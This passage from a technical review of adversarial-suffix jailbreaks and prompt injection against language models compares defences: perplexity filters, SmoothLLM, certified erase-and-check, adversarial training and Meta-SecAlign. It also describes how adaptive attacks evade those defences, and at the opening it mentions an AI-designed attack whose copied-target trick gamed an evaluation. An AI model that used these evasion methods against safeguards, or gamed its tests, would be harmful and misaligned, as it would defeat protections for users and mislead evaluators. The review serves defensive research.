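Testing on a different task exposed the copied-target trick without anyone reading the code. On Meta-SecAlign, the version that used the trick did worse than the best tuned baseline, while GPT-5.5's best legitimate version succeeded in 92% of cases on the 70-billion-parameter model.

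## Defences and how they hold up

A developer can try to stop an adversarial suffix before the model reads it, change how attention responds to it, or train the model to ignore it. Several defences of each kind cut GCG's success rate to a few per cent in their first tests. Many have done much worse against attacks designed to defeat them, and the guarantees some of them offer cover only narrow cases.

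### Filtering and editing the text

Optimised suffixes usually have high perplexity, so the simplest defence is to reject text to which a language model assigns very low probability. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. A second version of the filter checks the prompt ten tokens at a time, so that it can detect a strange ending after a long fluent request. On five open chat models, the two filters caught nearly every GCG suffix. They also rejected 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average, which is too many for a product that refuses every flagged prompt.

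An attacker who knows about the filter can add the perplexity term described earlier to the loss. This worked badly in 2023. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all of GCG's suffixes passed the first filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and with a larger weight they stopped working as jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues warned that better searches might change this, and later searches did. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a search that discards every candidate the filter would catch and still succeeds against Llama 2. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes that take little compute to find, work on many requests and have about the same perplexity as ordinary instructions, so a filter tuned to catch gibberish misses many of them.

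Other defences rewrite the prompt instead of rejecting it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase it, which usually dropped the suffix. They also tried splitting the same text into different tokens. A tokenizer builds long tokens by merging short ones, and skipping 40% of the merges at random might split "studying" into "study" and "ing". This changes the token sequence that the attacker optimised without changing the words.

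SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on adversarial suffixes being fragile. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a random $q$ per cent of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The table compares these defences on Vicuna against GCG suffixes optimised for undefended models.

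| Defence | Success before | Success after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity filter | 79% | 0% | Rejects 15% of ordinary instructions |
| Paraphrase | 79% | 5% | Answer quality about 10% lower |
| Varied tokenisation | 79% | 52% | Score on ordinary instructions falls from 54% to 48% |
| SmoothLLM | 98% | Below 1% | $N$ runs per prompt; a reasoning test falls from 77% to 72% |

Paraphrasing lowers the attack's success rate to 5%, the same as without any suffix. But the paraphraser is also a language model that an attacker can target. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a prompt that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, repeat a ten-token attack string exactly. Varied tokenisation is the weakest of the four defences, and on a third model, Falcon, it raised the attack's success rate from 70% to 78%.

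SmoothLLM needs few copies to be useful. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell to 14%. SmoothLLM loses accuracy because it answers damaged prompts. Robey and colleagues avoided this by using the copies only for the vote and, if the vote was safe, answering the original prompt. On an instruction-following test, this version did as well as the undefended model.

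Models handle unusual tokenisation badly partly because they almost never see it in training. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that splitting text into tokens at random lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on randomly split text largely prevented this, kept accuracy on normal text and required no extra computation to run the model. Splits chosen by an attacker were harder to withstand than random ones, and training helped most against them when it sampled all possible splits evenly. These tests used word puzzles and multiple-choice questions. It is still unknown whether the same training would make a model refuse a harmful request with an adversarial suffix.

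### What a certificate guarantees

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed more often than a stated rate. SmoothLLM's rests on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix $k$-unstable if it always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. From $k$ and the amount of editing one can work out $\alpha$, the probability that a single edited copy is safe. The vote among $N$ copies is then safe with probability

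$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.9$, this is above 99.9%. With $\alpha = 0.4$ it is 37%, slightly worse than with a single copy. Voting amplifies the more likely outcome for a single copy, so the defence works only if the suffix is fragile.

Real suffixes are fragile, but not in the all-or-nothing way that the proof needs. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed $k$ random characters in GCG suffixes for Llama 2 and fitted the success rate that remained:

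$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

Changing six characters reduces the share of suffixes that still work to about 4%, but the last term in the formula keeps it above 1% however many characters change. The guarantee therefore allows a share $\varepsilon$ of the edited suffixes to go on working. In a prompt of 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, 24 random changes include at least six in the suffix about 98% of the time, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the single-copy probability $\alpha$ is at least 0.93. Ten copies then give a very strong theoretical guarantee. Its weak point is that $\varepsilon$ was estimated from suffixes that nobody had optimised to survive editing.

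*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence called erase-and-check. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of $d$, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the defence treats the whole prompt as harmful. When the attacker has added at most $d$ tokens, one of the versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches harmful requests with a suffix at least as often as the filter catches them without one, whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. The filter caught 92% of harmful requests without a suffix when it was Llama 2 and 100% when it was a small trained classifier. The defence let through 97% and 98% of safe prompts, respectively.

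The guarantee requires much more computation once the attacker can put tokens anywhere. For a 70-token prompt with up to 20 attack tokens at the end, the filter has to check 21 versions. If the attack tokens can form one block at any position, it has to check about 1,200, and if they can be scattered, more than $10^{17}$. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants without the guarantee, one of which caught over 90% of GCG attacks while checking 30% of the versions.

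A third approach classifies a small random subset of the prompt's tokens, repeats this for many subsets, and takes a vote. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) defines the certified radius of such a scheme as the largest number of token edits that provably can't change the verdict. Most samples should contain no attack tokens, so the samples need to be small. If 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens are attack tokens, a sample of three avoids them about half the time, and a sample of ten only about 10% of the time. But three tokens are rarely enough to tell what somebody is asking for. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tries to ease this kind of conflict by repairing the damaged text before the model uses it.

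The theorems behind these certificates are still correct, but they don't cover rewritten requests. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several of these defences on 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play, with six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. These prompts have no added string to delete, because the whole text is the attack. A perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials, erasing more tokens made no difference, and random character edits sometimes raised the attacks' success rate. According to Pratap and colleagues, the outcome on such prompts depends on how the underlying model behaves.

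### Attention that discounts outliers

Hou and colleagues, whose least-squares account of attention came up earlier, turned it into a defence that needs no training. After computing the usual output $z$, their layer lowers the weight of every value that lies far from it, and averages again:

$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\rho'(\lVert v_j - z\rVert)}{2\lVert v_j - z\rVert}$$

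Here $\rho$ is the penalty that replaces the square. For the plain distance, $w_j$ is proportional to one over the distance. In the earlier example with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the ordinary average is 22. One round of reweighting brings it to 8.3, a second to 4.2 and a third to 3.8, near the median of 3.

A penalty of this type in Vicuna's attention layers cut the success rate of GCG suffixes to 1.8%, about as low as SmoothLLM gets, with a single run of the model. Three rounds more than double the running time of BERT, a much smaller model. The 1.8% applies only to suffixes optimised on ordinary Vicuna; Hou and colleagues separately tested attacks aimed directly at the modified model. On BERT, accuracy on news stories against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, rose only from 20% to 39%. The mitigation for hijacking similarly limits how much a few tokens can contribute,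 by shrinking the strongest attention links from the user's message.

### Training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness from the model itself. It looks for weights $\theta$ that do well even on the worst version of each input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

The set $B(x)$ holds every input the attacker could make from $x$, for example all the ways to add 20 tokens. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack finds. Because the weights keep changing, old attacks become less effective and the developer has to keep finding new ones.

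In adversarial training on images, fewer than ten gradient steps are enough for each inner attack. For text, a GCG search usually takes 256,000 model runs, so generating new attacks on 1,000 training examples would take 256 million. In 2023, Jain and colleagues considered this infeasible and instead trained on harmful prompts written by people. GCG's success rate fell only from 96% to 95%.

Adversarial training takes less computation if it attacks the embeddings instead of searching for token suffixes. The training program adds a small vector to each embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent, which takes a handful of steps because there are no tokens to choose. Latent adversarial training does the same to the residual stream at a middle layer. Neither method produces text that anybody could type, and a small change to an embedding may not reach the embedding of any other token. Researchers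 hope that a model which withstands the worst small change will also withstand real suffixes. The regression experiments gave some reason for optimism, since a few attack steps in training protected those models against much longer attacks.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these options on models that classify film reviews in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. R2D2 trains on real token attacks but saves compute by keeping and refreshing a pool of them. The percentages are GCG's success rates after training, and the last column gives the compute per training step for the Llama model, in trillions of operations.

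| Inner attack in training | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 97% | – |
| Tokens (R2D2) | 19% | 35% | 58% | 3,750 |
| Embeddings | 19% | 35% | 8% | 185 |
| Middle layer | 14% | 10% | 2% | 167 |
| Middle layer, low-rank | 33% | 26% | 15% | 140 |

Training Llama on stand-ins for token attacks took about a twentieth of the compute of training on real ones, and protected the model far better. R2D2 might catch up with more training, but that would take even more compute. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 94% or above throughout.

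The last row is the new method of He and colleagues. It freezes the model and trains a small correction to the residual stream $h$:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ define a few directions. The correction replaces the part of $h$ along them with a learned value, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest unchanged. On Llama, the correction has 0.0066% as many trained parameters as the model has in total. It has to cover the whole suffix. When it covered only the last token, GCG succeeded 61% of the time on Pythia, because attention in later layers could still carry information from the other attack tokens. Covering 20 tokens reduced this to 26%.

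To save more compute, the inner attack runs on a copy of the model that lacks a quarter of its feed-forward neurons. Removing that quarter raised GCG's success rate on Pythia from 26% to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%. On Qwen, random suffixes beat this defence 38% of the time, compared with 26% for GCG. GCG evidently didn't find the worst suffix there, so the percentages in the table are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. These results are also only for classifiers, and a chatbot can fail in many more ways.

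*Circuit breakers*, a method from 2024, trains the model's internal activations rather than changing the prompt. Training pushes the activations that accompany harmful text away from their original direction, so the model becomes incoherent if it starts a harmful answer. It also holds the activations for harmless text in place. The method is appealing because it shouldn't depend on how the attacker got the answer started.

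### Training against injected instructions

Meta-SecAlign deals with instructions planted in a document or web page. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give untrusted text its own role in the chat template and train the model to take no orders from it. In one of their examples, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data reads "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer $y_l$ is about yoga. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of an answer $y$, compared with the original model. Training minimises

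$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the new model is tied to the original. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely than it was, and the yoga answer less likely. There is no inner maximum here, only simple planted instructions, so the training is cheap.

An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the planted instruction at the end in training, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that was often the user's own. Putting the planted instruction at the start in some training examples fixed this and raised the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with tools, from 15.5% to 84.5%. Injections succeeded 36% of the time on one benchmark when the training answers came from GPT-5, compared with 4% when they came from the model itself,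 probably because part of the training went into imitating GPT-5's style.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the finished recipe cut the success rate of fixed injections from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. No score on benchmarks of general ability or agent work fell by more than 2.7 points, and the trained model needs no extra compute to run. Chen and colleagues also report that it resists GCG better than SecAlign does. However, the attack Claude designed in *Claudini* succeeded against the same 70-billion-parameter model in all 50 cases.

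### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can look strong because no attack has targeted it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) shows this with a harmless goal, making a model write the word "purple". On Llama 2, a system message forbidding the word held 86.3% of the time against suffixes optimised without that message. When the researchers ran the search again with the message in place, the defence almost never held. Perplexity filters failed similarly. One filter perfectly separated the first suffixes from natural prompts, but a search that took the filter into account found suffixes with lower perplexity than natural text.

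Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past all 12 defences they tested, including circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign, with success rates above 90% against most of them. They argue that the defences had looked stronger because the usual tests either reuse prompts that worked on another model or run a generic attack like GCG with little compute.

An adaptive test can also be too weak to show whether a defence works. Robey and colleagues tried one on SmoothLLM. Because SmoothLLM's random character edits have no gradient, they optimised suffixes on a substitute that blurs tokens instead. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones, which could mean either that SmoothLLM is robust or that the substitute was a poor guide.

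How much this matters depends on whom the defence has to stop. Jain and colleagues argue that perfect robustness to an attacker who knows everything is too strict a standard, and that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks require much more computation or relies on a filter whose weights stay secret. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure in any serious sense if an attacker can break it with a day on rented processors. Each position seems right for a different kind of attacker. A perplexity filter will stop somebody who pastes in an old suffix from the web, but a company whose agents handle money should assume that some attackers will do more than that.

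### Larger models and longer reasoning

Size alone offers little protection. GCG succeeded against the undefended classifiers in the table above 97% to 99% of the time at 1.4, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and in Howe and colleagues' broader comparison the trend varied by task. Size may matter more in combination with training. Middle-layer training left the fewest successful attacks on the largest model, while R2D2 left the most there. But the three models come from three developers, so this could be chance. Pratap and colleagues found that, within one kind of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. That reflects how developers train their models, and not necessarily the models' size.

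Longer reasoning is more likely to help, because it gives the model time to return to what the user asked. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its o1 models resisted many attacks better when given more time to reason, though some attacks still worked. Transferred injections very rarely succeeded on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with this, but those models also differ from the source model in size, training and developer. Reasoning also gives attackers a new target, since a suffix can make it much longer and raise the developer's costs.

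## How surveys have ordered the literature

Surveys classify attacks by different criteria, such as what the attacker changes, when the attack happens or what the attacker gains. The criterion determines which attacks are grouped together and whether readers learn that many of them use the same gradient search. The schemes can be compared using one example, in which an attacker runs GCG on an open model and gets a 20-token suffix that makes a bot explain chess even though it was instructed to discuss only cooking.

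### What the attacker changes

Before chatbots, surveys of attacks on text classifiers commonly sorted them by whether they changed a character, a word or a sentence. HotFlip's change to the last letter of "mood" is a character-level attack, and TextFooler's use of synonyms is a word-level one. In a well-known sentence-level attack on reading comprehension, Jia and Liang (2017) added to each passage a sentence that shared keywords with the question but didn't contain the answer. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) report in *In Transformer We Trust?* that the average score of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%, and to 7% when the added words didn't have to be grammatical.

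This order made sense when attackers wanted changes that a reader would overlook. The unit gives a rough idea of how visible a change is and which defence might undo it, since a spell checker can correct a changed letter but not a swapped synonym. The cooking bot's suffix doesn't fit well into this order because it leaves the request unchanged, and its 20 tokens may be words, word pieces or symbols that don't form a sentence. The order also separates attacks that share a method, such as HotFlip's character and word attacks, which use the same gradient estimate.

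### What kind of model the attacker targets

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Erfan Shayegani and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach. In *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), Wang, Walter and colleagues call the survey "modality-based", meaning that it sorts attacks by the kinds of input a model accepts. Shayegani also helped to present the tutorial *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The tutorial starts with text-only models, moves on to models that also accept other inputs and then to systems that contain a language model, and finishes with causes and defences.

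This order is good for teaching because each step gives the attacker another way in. But the suffix could appear at every step, and the search for it would be nearly the same each time. The attacker could type it into a text-only chatbot, combine it with an altered image, or plant it in an email that an assistant reads.

The 2026 survey of multimodal models by Jain and colleagues excludes preprints and includes text-only attacks only if someone has tested them on a model that accepts at least two kinds of input. It therefore omits the original GCG experiments, which appeared in a preprint and did not use such a model. The same suffix would qualify if peer-reviewed work included a test of it on a model that also accepts images.

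Mondal and Jagtap start from the architecture instead. They review transformers in language, vision and science under interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy, then cover applications from medicine to nuclear science. The adversarial suffix belongs under robustness, next to the universal triggers of 2019.

This arrangement includes evidence on whether attention causes adversarial weakness. Early claims that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, an older design without attention, were often based on comparing large transformers with smaller convolutional networks. When Bai and colleagues matched the two for size and training, the convolutional networks did as well or better against strong gradient attacks. In another study, attacks reduced the accuracy of both designs to nearly zero, but attacks made for one design rarely worked on the other. Attention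 therefore seems to change which attacks work without offering much protection.

The drawback is that "robustness" also covers inputs that nobody designed to mislead a model. Vision transformers correctly classified 28.1% of a set of naturally confusing photographs, while comparable convolutional networks classified 6.5%, but these results are weak evidence of how either would perform under a deliberate attack. The scheme also puts attacks and interpretability in separate chapters, although the two are related. Under interpretability, Mondal and Jagtap describe an experiment that moved a model's attention to entirely different words while barely changing its prediction. That result is a reason for caution when using a map of attention weights to explain why an adversarial suffix works.

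### When the attack happens

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) sorts attacks by phase: training, inference (when people use the model) and deployment as a service. This separates backdoor triggers from adversarial suffixes, which are short odd strings that change the output. A trigger can look just like a suffix, but someone planted the backdoor during training, whereas GCG searches for a weakness that the developer left by accident.

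The grouping by phase is inconsistent in places. Xu and Parhi name the third group after two harms, availability and integrity, and it includes an inference-time attack in which the prompt asks a model to repeat a word many times. Their training group includes BadChain, which puts a false reasoning step into the examples in a prompt and doesn't change the model's weights.

GCG became known as a jailbreak, but the survey mentions it under prompt injection, as the basis of two attacks, and calls it "Greek Coordinate Gradient". The survey's direct jailbreaks follow fixed strategies, translate the request into another language, or let one model learn to attack another, and a gradient search fits none of these groups. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that attackers use gradients to inject instructions and language models to write jailbreaks.

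### What the attacker wants

Wang and colleagues sort attacks by four attacker goals: extracting private information, making the model's output wrong or biased (integrity), making the model unavailable, and misusing it to produce harmful content. They call this the first taxonomy of attacks on language models based on attackers' objectives. They argue that it is useful because a security team that knows what an attacker wants can decide which defences matter most.

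Under this scheme, the cooking bot's suffix counts as misuse because it is a jailbreak. But the goal depends on the target text, not on the search algorithm. Geiping and colleagues used GCG for the other three goals as well by changing the target, so the same algorithm falls under all four. The survey places GBDA under integrity and GCG under misuse, though both use gradients to search for tokens that lower a loss.

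Jain and colleagues also sort by goal, but their four families are integrity (20 studies), safety and jailbreaks (21), control and injection (14), and poisoning during training (11). These counts cover the 65 studies they describe in full, with one study counted twice. Their second criterion is the attacker's knowledge of the model.

That axis can hide how an attacker found the input, because "black-box" also covers attacks optimised with gradients on a substitute model. For example, researchers tuned images on open vision encoders and then used them to make Google's Bard describe pictures wrongly. The cooking suffix likewise becomes a black-box attack when the attacker pastes it into a closed chatbot.

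Jain and colleagues also try to explain why attacks work by linking each family to weaknesses in the model. Some links are informative, for example that a multimodal model inherits the flaws of its vision encoder. Others are circular, such as listing "jailbreaking and safety bypass" among the weaknesses that explain jailbreaks. The survey has a separate entry for inputs that manipulate attention, which is closer to the findings of the experiments on GCG suffixes in Gemma.

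### Several labels for one attack

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies every attack on five axes: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it uses the same four goals as Wang and colleagues.

The cooking suffix is an attack on a deployed generative system by someone who can query it and wants to misuse it. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an optimisation-based direct prompting attack, separate from jailbreaks written by hand or by another model, and trace the method back to HotFlip.

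If the attacker hides the same 20 tokens in a recipe on a web page, the attack becomes an indirect prompt injection. The attacker must now control a resource the bot reads, and the victim is often the user. This is the clearest account in the surveys of how identical tokens can be used in different attacks.

The drawback is some duplication. In the index, prompt injection has a single identifier but appears under all four goals for generative AI. The broadest division, between predictive and generative AI, also puts HotFlip's attack on a news classifier in a different chapter from GCG.

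The current edition of NIST's taxonomy dates from March 2025, but earlier versions go back to before chatbots were widely used. The NCCoE, a cybersecurity centre within NIST, released an early draft, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) published the previous full edition. In June 2025, NIST noted on its publication page that the first page of the current edition's index contains an error, to be corrected in a later update.

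| Survey | Date | Scope | Sorted by | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-chatbot surveys | Before late 2022 | Text classifiers | Unit changed | Spread across the units |
| Shayegani and colleagues | 2023 | Language models | Kinds of input | Not a main division |
| Fu and colleagues | 2024 | Language models and systems built on them | Kind of model or system | Not a main division |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Language models, from training to use | Attacker's goal | GBDA under integrity, GCG under misuse |
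| Vassilev and colleagues | March 2025 | Predictive and generative AI | Five axes | A group of their own under direct prompting |
| Xu and Parhi | 2025 | Language models and agents | Phase, partly harm | GCG under prompt injection only |
| Mondal and Jagtap | 2026 | Transformers in language, vision and science | Aspect of trust, then application | Universal triggers for text, several attacks for images |
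| Jain and colleagues | 2026 | Models with two or more kinds of input | Goal, then attacker's knowledge | Mostly changes to images |

### Jailbreak, prompt injection, adversarial example

The surveys classify the cooking suffix differently. Xu and Parhi say that a jailbreak gets past a model's built-in safeguards, while a prompt injection exploits the model's difficulty in telling the developer's instructions from the user's text. The cooking rule is a developer's instruction, so by their definition the suffix is an injection. Wang and colleagues treat prompt injection as a technique and jailbreaking as one use of it, which makes the suffix both. Jain and colleagues reserve "jailbreak" for attacks that elicit prohibited or harmful output. An explanation of chess is neither harmful nor against a safety policy, so they would presumably put the suffix under control and injection.

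The suffix is again both a jailbreak and a prompt injection under NIST's definitions. A jailbreak is a direct attack that gets around restrictions on the output, and a prompt injection exploits the joining of untrusted text to a more trusted prompt. If the bot had no system message and refused only because of its training, the same suffix would be a jailbreak but not an injection. NIST isn't quite consistent, because its glossary defines every jailbreak as a direct attack by the user, but its chapter on indirect injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques.

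"Injection" also suggests that the added text contains an instruction. For suffixes this is doubtful, given the results in *FlipJev*.

Definitions of "adversarial example" differ mainly on whether the change has to be small. NIST's main text requires similarity to the original, but its glossary requires only a modified sample that makes the model misbehave, and a suffix clearly meets that definition. Wang and colleagues say that people often can't perceive the change. Jain and colleagues limit its size, $\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$. With $p = 0$, this counts how many elements change, so a suffix could have a size of 20 and be called small, even though anyone would notice it.

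These disagreements over terms have practical consequences, since a benchmark for "jailbreaks" may leave out the attacks that matter most to a company whose assistant reads email. Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by stating who supplied the tokens, whose rule the model broke and how they checked the answer.

### Claims that surveys pass on

Surveys mostly report other people's experiments and tend to leave out the conditions. Wang and colleagues write that GCG suffixes from small open models broke the alignment of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They give no success rates, although the suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2. Vassilev and colleagues treat transfer between models as established and conclude that attackers can use open models to attack closed ones. Meade and colleagues had already disputed such transfer in 2024.

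Surveys also quote numbers without their context. Wang and colleagues give an unsafe-output rate of up to 80.92% for one attack that uses other languages and a success rate of 79% for another, but the first figure is for ChatGPT and the second comes from work on GPT-4. Because the models, prompts and judges differ, readers can't tell from these figures which attack is stronger.

Mondal and Jagtap make a more serious mistake, because it affects their conclusion about transformers. They describe the sixteen reading-comprehension models of 2017 as transformers, but none of them used that design, which was only published that year. They also cite a universal trigger that ruined a sentiment classifier as a sign of how transformers combine tokens, but that classifier wasn't a transformer either. These results are better evidence that the weakness is not specific to transformers.

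### Which survey to read

NIST's taxonomy is the best choice for a security team that needs a common vocabulary. It links attacks to mitigations, and in it NIST advises developers to design systems assuming that a model may produce malicious output. Someone deciding which harms to guard against first can start with the survey by Wang and colleagues, which uses categories that take little technical background to understand. Xu and Parhi's survey is most useful on backdoors and poisoned training data, and weakest on GCG.

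Jain and colleagues' survey is useful for developers of assistants that accept images or speech. Mondal and Jagtap cover the widest range of applications for scientists who use transformers outside language, though the older results are worth checking against the original papers. None of these surveys is a good guide to how the gradient searches work or which is strongest. *Claudini* is more useful for that because its researchers ran the attacks themselves, giving each the same budget.
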